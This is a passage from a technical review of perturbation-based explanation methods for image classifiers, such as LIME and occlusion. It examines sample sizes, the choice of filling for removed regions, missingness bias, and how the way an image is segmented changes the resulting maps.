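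This bound is too large to be useful for setting n. For 60 regions, the default width, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound with its constants included requires about 10⁴⁹ altered images, but 60 regions allow only about 10¹⁸ different ones. The bound is this large because the proof allows for the smallest weight that any image could have, which is about 0.0003 at the default width, while most altered images have weights near 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the guarantee as poor when there are many regions or the width is small.

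Tan and colleagues' own sample-size bound for LIME contains the factor 2^(8d), which grows exponentially with the number of regions, d, while their bound for GLIME-Binomial grows only with d⁵. They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. But both bounds give sample sizes that are sufficient and may not be necessary, so the gap between them does not prove that LIME needs that many. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for LIME without the penalty does not grow exponentially with d.

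A rough estimate from ordinary regression is more useful. With p = 0.5 and equal weights, the random error of a coefficient is about

2r / √n

where r is the surrogate's typical error. For r = 0.2, this is 0.013 with 1,000 images and 0.033 with 150, provided that n is well above the number of regions. Halving the error takes four times as many images. Two superpixels whose true coefficients differ by only 0.01 can easily swap places at n = 1,000, which is why the first few superpixels on a map are usually more stable than the next fifteen.

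Better sampling can reduce the number of classifier queries. LEMON (Collaris and colleagues, 2023) samples directly from the desired neighbourhood instead of reweighting samples, much as GLIME does, but its experiments use tabular data. Green LIME (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) uses the theory of experimental design to choose inputs that provide more information about the coefficients per query. It also concerns tabular data, particularly models that predict a number rather than a class. Its approach could suit images, because image regions are either present or absent, like the two-level factors in classical experiments, but results on tables do not show how many queries it would save on photographs.

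### Is local fidelity the right standard?

Tan and colleagues argue that LIME's altered images are too far from the photograph to describe the classifier's local behaviour. On ImageNet, they put the typical distance at about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. Setting half of the values to zero would give about this distance, since √0.5 is 0.71. LIME's default, which fills superpixels with their average colour, should keep the images closer to the photograph.

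However, the user may want a large distance. Someone who asks whether a classifier would still predict "wolf" without the snow is asking about the effect of a large change. Adding slight noise to the snow does not measure that effect, however well the surrogate predicts the result. The score may also be flat around the photograph, which is partly why Garreau and Mardaoui rejected the gradient there as an approximation to LIME. So fidelity within a small ball of pixel values is the wrong standard for questions about removal, and GLIME-Gauss's advantage by that standard does not make its maps better answers to them.

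This defence justifies removing whole regions, but not removing half of them at once. An image without the snow is far from the photograph in pixel values but differs from it in only one or a few regions. LIME's software almost never tests such an image when there are 100 superpixels. In the four-region example, the surrogate fitted at p = 0.5 predicts that removing A will lower the score by 0.2, but the score does not change.

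Narrowing the kernel is an inefficient way to close this gap, because it discards most of the images after the classifier has scored them. Raising p to 0.95 produces the relevant images directly, although each region is then missing from only about 50 images in 1,000. Occlusion is an even simpler way to measure the effect of removing a single region. It needs 101 images for 100 regions and gives the same result on every run.

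## What should replace a removed region?

Occlusion gives the same map on every run, but the map still depends on what replaces the removed region. Only vision transformers can work without a replacement.

A replacement can cause two kinds of error, and most replacements reduce one but increase the other. If the replacement looks unnatural, the score may change because the image has become strange, and the map then shows evidence in the region that was never there. A natural-looking replacement may put the removed evidence back, which leaves the region blank on the map even though the classifier relies on it.

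### Constant colours

For a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the replacement. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a dark pixel with value 0.1 and weight 1 gets these contributions:

| Replacement | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.9 |

The pixel counts slightly in favour of the class when black replaces it and heavily against the class when white does. All three numbers are correct because each describes a different change. Averaging over random shades between black and white is also a choice of replacement, and for a linear classifier it gives −0.4, the same as mid-grey.

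A constant colour can represent missing content only in images with an empty background. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, a black pixel means that nobody wrote there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) note in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that fixed background values suit only simple images of this kind. In a photograph, black may be part of the content, such as a shadow, a tyre or an animal.

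By default, LIME fills a removed region with the region's average colour. This avoids harsh contrasts but leaves an evenly coloured region almost unchanged. For example, Wagner and colleagues found that VGG16 relied on yellow to recognise school buses, but a plain yellow panel filled with its average colour would stay yellow, so LIME would give it almost no credit.

### When the network reacts to the gap

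Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term missingness bias for errors a network makes because of the removed regions rather than the remaining ones. They blacked out 16 × 16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. As they blacked out more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This happened whether they blacked out the most or the least conspicuous squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels had little to do with the picture.

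The labels make some sense, since a photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword. But a perturbation method attributes the fall in the original score to the loss of the content under the squares. Other fillings, including the data set's average colour and random colours, had much the same effect.

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight fill colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. For each pair of colours, they compared the squares that LIME ranked highest. On ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists would. Sampling noise may explain part of this, because LIME used only 1,000 altered images to score 196 squares.

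They also blacked out the top-ranked squares and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its prediction. LIME maps made for ResNet-50 did no better than maps made for a different network or random maps, and neither did masks from a version of Fong and Vedaldi's search. These results do not prove that the maps were wrong, because the test used the same black squares that confused the network.

Training can reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the squares blacked out, its LIME maps did clearly better than the others in the same test. The original networks had been trained only on random crops and mirror images. The bias therefore depends on training as well as architecture, which fits Blücher and colleagues' finding that a ResNet-50 trained with a newer scheme was less affected by plain patches.

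In a 2021 study of text classifiers, Hase, Xie and Bansal argued more generally that training does not determine how a model responds to inputs unlike its training data. The model's scores on such inputs therefore depend partly on chance factors, such as its random starting weights, and so do explanations computed from those scores. Their remedy was also to include altered inputs in the training data.

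Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found similar effects with LIME's grey superpixels. They collected 100,000 altered images from 200 photographs, and ResNet-50 assigned about a fifth of them to just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. In one photograph, hiding part of a freight car behind a grey square lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out superpixels around the car while leaving the car in view lowered it to 0.003.

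A strange replacement can also favour a particular class. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, explained a ResNet18 that classifies hair colour in small portraits, and found that black patches pushed its predictions towards "black hair". They also scored each kind of altered image by how far the network's internal response to it lay from its responses to training images, with higher scores meaning more unusual images.

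| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Regions filled by a generative model | 418 |
| Regions filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Regions blurred | 496 |
| Regions filled with grey | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Regions filled with black | 717 |
| Pure noise | 1,388 |

Portraits with black patches were more unusual to this network than photographs of unrelated objects. Filling each superpixel with its average colour scored almost as well as generative filling, but this may not hold for larger pictures. The portraits measured only 64 × 64 pixels, so each superpixel was small and its average colour was often close to the original.

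A control can separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of making the image look strange. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), which studies medical models that answer questions about images, applies the same filling to a second area of the same shape and size elsewhere in the picture. In a test with 381 questions, filling the relevant region clearly affected a model trained to depend on it, while filling the other area had little effect. For an image classifier, if covering a dog lowers the score by 0.4 and covering an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 0.1, roughly 0.3 of the drop comes from losing the dog. The estimate is rough because the second area may also contain evidence, and because the same patch can look stranger in one place than another.

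### Blur and noise

Blur keeps a region's colours and large shapes, so the gap is less noticeable. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced the missingness bias of ResNets but did not remove it. Blur also left evidence behind, since they could still roughly tell what many completely blurred photographs showed.

Networks can still recognise some heavily blurred photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi had in their mask search. ResNet-50's average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. For such photographs, even a mask that blurs the whole image may not bring the score close to zero.

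Agarwal and Nguyen also cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. One was inpainting, in which a generative model completes a picture from its surroundings. Another network, Inception-v3, then classified the results.

| Filling | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

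They conclude that inpainting removes evidence more effectively than blur or grey. One likely reason is that blur, grey and noise all leave the bird's outline visible. However, noise produced the lowest accuracy even though the outline remained. We cannot tell from accuracy whether noise destroyed more evidence or merely confused the network. Even perfect removal would not necessarily bring accuracy down to 0.1%, because a background such as a lake or reed bed narrows down the species.

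In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) use much weaker changes. Instead of painting over superpixels, their version of LIME adds a little noise to them, blurs them slightly or lowers their contrast. They chose these changes because they are common in real photographs. They explained a vision transformer's predictions for 25 pictures and for distorted copies, and measured how much each map changed between the original and the copy.

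LIME's maps were at least as stable as those from the standard method when it altered regions with the same kind of change as the distortion and weighted the altered images by cosine distance. Weighting by MS-SSIM instead, a measure of how similar two images look to people, made the maps even more stable.

But stability is weak evidence here. A superpixel blurred over 3 × 3 pixels still shows nearly everything it did before, so the map describes sensitivity to slight blurring rather than to removal. The stability measure also adds up squared differences between map values, and these differences are small if a weak change hardly moves the score, because LIME's coefficients are then small too.

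### Patches from other photographs

A patch from another photograph has natural colours and texture, although it rarely fits its surroundings. KernelSHAP fills missing regions in this way.

In *Investigating Neighborhood Generation Methods for Explanations of Obscure Image Classifiers* (2019), Guidotti, Monreale and Cariaggi tested whether such patches improve LIME. They explained Inception v3's predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, including wolves, clocks, shops and bicycles. In each photograph, they marked by hand the area that best represented the labelled object.

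They compared LIME with four variants that divide the photograph into a grid of 8 × 8 cells. LIME# fills removed cells with a plain colour. R-LIME# uses the corresponding cell of a random photograph. C-LIME# chooses that photograph only from those that look similar, using 20 groups produced by a clustering algorithm. H-LIME# tosses a coin for each cell to decide whether the patch comes from the similar group or from the other photographs.

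Precision is the share of the highest-ranked regions that lie wholly inside the marked area. The table gives the average over all photographs for the top 10, 15 and 30 regions.

| Method | Replacement | Top 10 | Top 15 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (superpixels) | plain colour | 0.485 | 0.437 | 0.367 |
| LIME# | plain colour | 0.521 | 0.469 | 0.393 |
| R-LIME# | random photographs | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.384 |
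| C-LIME# | similar photographs | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.384 |
| H-LIME# | both kinds | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.396 |

Top-10 precision varied widely between photographs, with standard deviations near 0.26. With 1,000 photographs, chance would typically shift the difference between two averages by only about 0.01. LIME#'s lead of 0.036 over LIME is therefore probably real, but it is a poor guide to any single image. The lead comes from the regions rather than the replacement, since both methods fill removed regions with a plain colour.

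The four grid methods allow a fairer comparison of replacements. For the top ten regions, plain colour did best, scoring 0.044 higher than random patches. From 15 regions onwards, the mixed scheme had slightly higher precision. The F-measure combines precision with the share of the marked area covered, and LIME# also had the best F-measure at every number of regions from 10 to 30. The more natural patches therefore brought no clear benefit.

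Guidotti and colleagues attribute the weak result of C-LIME# to the second error described above. If a patch of bicycle wheel replaces another wheel, the score hardly falls, so the wheel seems irrelevant. This explanation is plausible, but their figures barely support it, because C-LIME# and R-LIME# differ by only 0.004 for the top ten regions and are equal for the top 30.

Precision here also rewards overlap with the object, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

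Patches are easier to use when a whole component of the image can be swapped at once. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) use artificial data sets made by pasting birds or cars onto separate backgrounds, so they can change a bird's background without creating a patchwork. They also discard pairs of images in which the edit failed, changed something else or left obvious traces. Ordinary photographs are not stored as separate layers, so an inpainting model has to generate the missing part.

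### Generative infilling

Chang and colleagues define the score without a region as an average over plausible fillings:

p(class | rest) = average of p(class | rest, filling), with fillings drawn from p(filling | rest)

Suppose the rest of a photograph suggests an 80% chance that a removed region contained grass and a 20% chance that it contained sand. If the classifier's score is 0.9 with grass and 0.4 with sand, the score without the region is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Zintgraf and colleagues computed such averages for one square at a time. FIDO, a later method by Chang and colleagues, fills scattered gaps together.

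FIDO gives each pixel a probability of staying in the image. It draws masks from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels and scores the resulting images. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities over 300 batches to keep the class score high with as few original pixels as possible. The final probabilities form the map. Producing a map took about a minute on a graphics processor in 2018.

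Chang and colleagues compared six fillings: the average colour, blur, random colours, the average of the surrounding pixels, and two inpainting models. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, the stronger inpainting model left the smallest part of the map outside the annotators' box around the object. They interpreted this as a sign of fewer artefacts. A less favourable explanation is that the model restores the removed background, which hides the classifier's reliance on that background and so also moves the map towards the object.

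Chang and colleagues also removed pixels in the order given by each map and filled the gaps with the same strong inpainting model. FIDO's maps made with this model needed the fewest pixels removed to lower the score. As they acknowledge, the matching replacement gave these maps an advantage, but maps made with the other inpainting model and with local averages also beat those made with blur, random colours and the average colour.

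Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting model to three existing methods and tested them on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. Lower values are better in both tests. The localisation error comes from the same kind of box test that Elliott and colleagues used.

| Method | Usual replacement | Localisation error: usual → inpainted | Deletion score: usual → inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | grey | 41.9% → 39.0% | 0.200 → 0.177 |
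| LIME | grey | 28.1% → 26.6% | 0.136 → 0.117 |
| Mask search | blur | 24.4% → 24.0% | 0.153 → 0.131 |

The deletion scores are more informative. The test replaced pixels with grey, which should have helped the grey versions of occlusion and LIME, but the inpainted versions did better. The gains are modest, given that random maps scored 0.208. FIDO scored 0.164, worse than LIME with grey patches.

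The two errors are hard to separate in one of Agarwal and Nguyen's measurements. Covering an area outside the object's box with a grey square changed the probability of the class by 0.09 on average, while filling the same areas with the inpainting model changed it by 0.04. They attribute the larger change to the unnatural look of the grey squares. But the difference could also arise if the classifier used the background and the inpainting model painted similar background back in.

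Whether a mask search uses deletion or preservation also matters. Chang and colleagues chose preservation because deletion produced more artefacts, probably because it is easy to lower one class's score by raising any of the 999 others. Agarwal and Nguyen recommend deletion instead. Their inpainting model was trained to fill holes using the surrounding scene, so it removed birds convincingly. But when it had to generate a whole background from the bird alone, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. In a preservation search, this puts evidence for the class in the region that should contain none.

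*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative models constrain too much what can fill a removed region. It combines FIDO's search with knockoffs, synthetic variables that imitate the statistical dependence between the original ones.

Ademi and colleagues drop the idea of filling a gap. Their method, POMELO, lets a generative model change the whole portrait at once. One version converts the portrait into a code, blends this with a random code and converts the result back into a face. Since no region is simply present or absent, the surrogate model needs a graded input for each one:

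r = 1 − (change in the region's pixels) / (largest possible change)

An unchanged region gets 1, and a completely changed one gets 0. LIME's regression then runs on these values instead of only ones and zeros. This can reveal features spread over many regions, such as hair colour, which standard LIME can miss because randomly removing superpixels rarely hides all the hair at once. Maps from this version matched hand-drawn outlines of the hair better than LIME's did, although this again measures plausibility. In deletion and insertion tests, the ranking of the methods depended on the replacement used, and each method did best with its own replacement.

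Generative replacements take longer to compute, by an amount that depends on the model. For 1,000 small portraits, Ademi and colleagues needed about 2 seconds with ordinary replacements, 5 with the blended codes and 35 with a diffusion model. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainting model took 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics processor, which adds more than three minutes to a LIME map with 1,000 altered images. The generative model also has to be trained on pictures like those used to train the classifier, so a suitable one may not exist for unusual medical or industrial images.

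### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers choose different fillings partly because they disagree about what removal should mean. Marginal removal, which KernelSHAP uses, draws the filling without regard to the rest of the image, while conditional removal, which FIDO attempts, draws a filling that fits the rest.

In this example, images have two regions, one for a duck's bill and one for water. The bill and the water are both present in half of the training images and both absent in the other half. One duck classifier returns 1 if it detects the bill and 0 otherwise, regardless of the water. The photograph being explained shows both the bill and the water.

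With marginal removal, half of the fillings for the bill region contain a bill, so the score averages 0.5 when that region is removed. Removing the water has no effect. With conditional removal, visible water implies a bill, so the filling always restores the bill and the score stays at 1. A map made by removing one region at a time would then be blank.

The Shapley values show the disagreement more fully. The second row of the table describes a classifier that detects only the water.

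| Classifier | Marginal: bill, water | Conditional: bill, water |
|---|---|---|
| Detects only the bill | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Detects only the water | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Conditional removal cannot distinguish these two classifiers, because they give the same score to every image in the data. For each classifier, it assigns importance to a region that the classifier ignores. Marginal removal identifies the region each classifier uses, but it requires testing them on images of ducks without water and water without ducks, which never appeared in training.

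*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) named the two positions and argues that the right choice depends on the application. An engineer needs the marginal rule to find out which pixels affect a classifier's output, but a scientist using a classifier to learn which parts of an image carry information about a disease may prefer the conditional rule. The conditional rule divides credit between two regions that carry the same information.

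Marginal removal can produce misleading explanations because it relies on unfamiliar altered images, on which a model can behave differently than on real ones. Conditional removal reduces this risk, but even a perfect inpainting model would not settle the dispute between the two approaches. The better it fills a region with what normally accompanies the rest of the image, the more completely it restores any evidence that the rest implies.

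The choice of replacement matters most when the explanation is meant to find unwanted cues. If Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier relies on snow, an inpainting model will replace a removed patch of snow with more snow, because snow surrounds it. The classifier's score then stays high, and the map doesn't mark the snow as important. Even if the mask covers the entire background, an inpainting model trained on images where wolves mostly appear in snow may paint the snow back in. A grey patch looks less natural, but it does remove the snow.

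POMELO can make the opposite error. Ademi and colleagues describe a data set in which every blond person has blue eyes. Their generative model would change hair and eyes together, so the map would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. They say this helps users find spurious correlations, and that the method explains the model and its data together. But a user cannot tell from the map whether the correlation affects the classifier or exists only in the photographs.

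### Dropping tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into squares and encodes each square and its position as a list of numbers called a token. Because the model accepts a shorter sequence of tokens, the software can remove a region by deleting its tokens before the first attention layer, without choosing replacement pixels. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

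Jain and colleagues compared this procedure on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with blackening squares on ResNet-50. ViT-S kept its original prediction until many more squares had been removed, and when its label did change, the new one was usually related. With parts of a flatworm photograph removed, ViT-S labelled it a flatworm or a sea slug, while ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. In 2025, Kang and colleagues showed further examples in which a transformer still recognised a partly removed object and ResNet-50 did not.

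Both the network and the procedure contribute to this advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares of the image, ViT-S showed less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced its bias further. Retraining ViT-S with half of its tokens missing hardly changed the results, so the original network already worked well on incomplete images.

The LIME maps for ViT-S also did better. When Jain and colleagues removed the squares each map ranked highest, ViT-S's prediction changed fastest with its own maps, followed by maps made for an identical network with different starting weights. Random maps and maps made for ResNet-50 had little effect. LIME's maps for ViT-S do not vary with the fill colour, but this is less impressive because a dropped token has no colour.

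Dropping tokens has practical limits. It removes only whole squares, so removing a superpixel with a curved outline means dropping every square it touches, which leaves a gap larger than the superpixel. A token is either present or absent, which rules out the soft masks that gradient-based searches adjust step by step. The method also doesn't work on convolutional networks.

If a dog's tokens are removed, the transformer has no information about what is in that region, whereas a realistic filling replaces the dog with background, such as the sofa it was sitting on. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the shape of the gap, so a dog-shaped hole could in principle still count as evidence for a dog.

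## How do the size and shape of the regions change the map?

A vision transformer already divides an image into square patches, which it turns into tokens, and these patches can serve as the regions. For other networks, someone has to choose how to divide the image. This choice limits how much detail a map can show, because LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a region the same value.

### Ways to divide an image

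The simplest division is a grid of squares, which ignores the contents of the picture, but Guidotti and colleagues found that grid cells matched hand-marked objects slightly better than LIME's superpixels did. In occlusion, a sliding window with overlapping positions makes the map look finer, but each measurement still applies to a whole square. Halving the step also quadruples the number of altered images.

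Superpixel algorithms divide an image into regions that follow its colours. Quickshift, LIME's default, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It links each point to a nearby point in a denser part of this space, and pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a superpixel. SLIC also uses colour and position, but the user chooses the approximate number of regions. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), SLIC spreads that many centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

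These algorithms have no information about objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that one superpixel can therefore contain parts of different objects, and that adding a little noise to a photograph can change LIME's map.

Large segmentation models learn from many images to outline objects and their parts. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, introduce DSEG-LIME, which combines LIME with one of these models, SAM (Segment Anything). DSEG-LIME queries SAM at a grid of 32 × 32 points, discards segments smaller than 500 pixels, and arranges the rest in a tree, where a car, for example, sits above its doors and windscreen. It assigns pixels that belong to no segment to the nearest one. LIME first explains the prediction in terms of whole objects. The user can then split the most influential objects into their parts and run LIME again.

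### Too small or too large

Small regions can miss evidence that the classifier finds in several places. In the four-region example, occlusion gives each dog a value of 0, although covering all three dogs with one square would lower the score by 0.8.

Large regions combine different effects into one score. Suppose a dog raises the logit for "dog" by 2 and a cat beside it lowers the logit by 2. A region that contains both animals scores 0, although each animal affects the logit. A region that contains the dog and some irrelevant grass scores 2, and the map colours the grass as strongly as the dog.

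Garreau and Mardaoui calculated how LIME's values depend on the cut for a simple classifier, a shape detector for greyscale images. It scores 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the photograph contains the shape, p regions each hold some of it, and black replaces removed regions. The score is then 1 only if all p regions are visible. With LIME's coin tosses, this happens with probability 1/2^p, or 1/2^(p−1) if one of the regions is already known to be visible. When the kernel is very wide, LIME's coefficient is twice the difference between these two means:

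2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1)

| Regions holding part of the shape | Mean score if one of them is visible | Overall mean score | LIME coefficient of each | Sum of their coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Regions outside the shape get 0. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit with five runs of 1,000 altered images each, and LIME's coefficients were close to the predictions. They describe the importance as evenly divided among the shape's regions, but from three regions onwards the total also shrinks. Occlusion would give each of these regions 1 however many there are, and the Shapley value of each would be 1/p.

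With ten regions, each coefficient is about 0.002, which is no larger than its typical random error with 1,000 altered images. In about 38% of such runs, none of the random images shows the whole shape.

The coefficient does not depend on how much of the shape a region holds. If a superpixel border moves so that a single pixel of the shape falls into a neighbouring region, that region's coefficient becomes 1/2, and the coefficient of the region with the rest of the shape drops from 1 to 1/2. This is an extreme case, because few real networks would change their prediction over one pixel.

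The replacement colour also affects the count. If LIME fills regions with their average colour instead of black, a bright enough region stays above the threshold and no longer counts towards p.

The same halving occurs when any one part of an object is enough for the classifier to recognise it. The score is then 0 only if all p regions are missing, and the coefficient is again 1/2^(p−1). Dividing the object into more regions therefore shrinks LIME's coefficients in both cases, while a single region around the whole object has a coefficient of 1.

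### Three hundred pipelines

Pihlgren and Främling measured how much the way an image is divided matters compared with other choices. They built over 300 pipelines by combining ways of dividing the image, choosing which regions to remove and calculating the map. The regions were either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC superpixels grown from 49 centres. They explained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, which took nearly a billion queries. They scored the maps by SRG, the gap between the results of removing the least important pixels first and removing the most important first. They report SRG as a percentage, so 25.8 means 0.258.

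The first table compares ways of choosing the altered images. The column names refer only to the formula that turns scores into a map, and LIME here is an ordinary regression without a kernel. PDA stands for Prediction Difference Analysis.

| Altered images | Number | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region removed | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region left | 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
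| Random | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 to 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Fullest and emptiest first | 400 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Fullest and emptiest first | 4,000 to 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random images, the four formulas scored between 24.0 and 25.8. Starting instead with the images that had the most and fewest regions left lowered the scores by 5.2 to 10.9 points. The SHAP formula also did worse, although this sampling scheme imitates KernelSHAP's default. The SRG test may favour random sampling, because most of the test's images lack many regions at once.

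The formula does matter with only 50 random images, where LIME and SHAP fall to 6.8 while PDA and RISE score 16.0. The gap is gone at 400 images. LIME and SHAP probably do worse with 50 images because their regression has about 50 unknowns, one for each region plus the intercept, which so few images barely determine. PDA and RISE only calculate averages, which need fewer images.

The second table compares the regions, with results averaged over all the sampling schemes. "Per pixel" means that the map fades between neighbouring regions. Pihlgren and Främling alter a region most strongly at its centre and less towards its edge. Each pixel's value is the average of the regions' values, weighted by how strongly each region's removal altered that pixel. For example, if removing two regions with values 4 and 0 altered a border pixel equally, that pixel gets a value of 2.

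| Regions | Values | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | per region | 15.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Grid | per pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | per region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

Using SLIC instead of a grid adds 2.2 to 2.9 points when each region has one value. Fading adds 1.6 to 2.1 points on a grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 with SLIC. The formulas differ by 0.9 to 1.3 points within a row. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation and per-pixel values matter more than the formula. The table supports this for segmentation and for fading on a grid, but not for fading with SLIC. The choice of altered images has a larger effect than segmentation, fading or the formula. Some of the gain from fading may come from smoothness alone, since Song and colleagues found that blurring a map raises its score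 in other removal tests.

All the pipelines used about 49 regions, so the experiment compares the shapes of regions but not their sizes. The three networks are convolutional and date from 2015 or earlier. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether a higher SRG makes a map more useful to people.

### Segments that follow objects

Knab and colleagues tested whether LIME improves when its regions match whole objects. They compared SAM's segments with those of SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb's algorithm and watershed. Felzenszwalb's algorithm merges similar neighbouring pixels, and watershed grows regions from seed points until they meet. They adjusted the settings so that all five produced a similar number of regions, about 21 per image.

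The experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs. LIME ran with 256 altered images per photograph, and the explanation consisted of at most the three highest-ranked regions. These regions were then removed to see whether the label changed. The table gives the number of photographs, out of 100, for which it did.

| Network | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
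| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 31 | 39 | 31 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 62 | 55 | 53 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 82 | 74 | 62 | 63 | 67 |

SAM's lead was large for EfficientNetB4 and small for ConvNeXt. Its explanations were also larger than the others on all four networks. On the vision transformer, they had an average size of 0.20, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 for the others. Removing more of an image is more likely to change the label, so the larger size may explain part of SAM's lead.

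Other tests gave less clear results. When Knab and colleagues gave EfficientNetB4 only the explanation as input, its label stayed the same for 77 images with SAM, 79 with watershed and 74 with SLIC. They also removed regions one by one until the label changed and added up the network's confidence along the way, where a lower total is better. Standard LIME scored 1.12 with SAM and 0.81 with SLIC. Three modified versions of LIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with SAM, although they hardly differed from standard LIME on most other measures.

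In a study, 87 participants gave SAM's segments an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 1.99 to 3.25 for those of the other four algorithms. These ratings measure plausibility, or how convincing the segments look to people. A segment around a whole dog looks convincing even if the classifier needs only the head.

Knab and colleagues expect less benefit where recognising the relevant features takes specialist knowledge. Tuning an older algorithm can also help. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) reports that, on biological images, quickshift did about 37% better with adjusted settings than with LIME's defaults, and a compact version of watershed did best.

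### Text boxes and hidden codes

Documents are a harder case for superpixels, because their content lies in text and layout rather than in patches of colour. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels and grids with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. In each case, they replaced the removed regions with black.

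The table shows the rank correlation between repeated runs, followed by the insertion score (higher is better) and the deletion score (lower is better).

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
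| Text boxes, rest cut by a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest cut by a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement fell as the number of regions grew, even when the text boxes stayed the same. The kernel may have contributed. Telnoff and colleagues used Euclidean distance with a width of 1 for every division. If their software squares the distance, as LIME's does, most altered images get almost no weight when there are many regions.

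Text boxes alone did best on insertion and deletion, probably not only because they match the text but also because they leave the paper around it white. The other divisions can turn that paper black. Adding the rest of the page as one more region lowered the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. Quickshift scored low on both tests, which suggests that the network's confidence fell sharply on most partly blackened pages, whatever the order of removal.

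The division also affected whether LIME exposed a known flaw in classifiers. Many pages in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the document type, and earlier studies found that classifiers exploit them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC regions, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39.

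They attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the surrounding background. With the shape detector, however, a region that holds the whole code keeps its full value no matter how much blank paper it also contains. The value drops when borders split the code among several superpixels, so splitting may be the cause instead. An analyst could test either explanation by covering only the code and recording the change in score.

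### Floods in radar images

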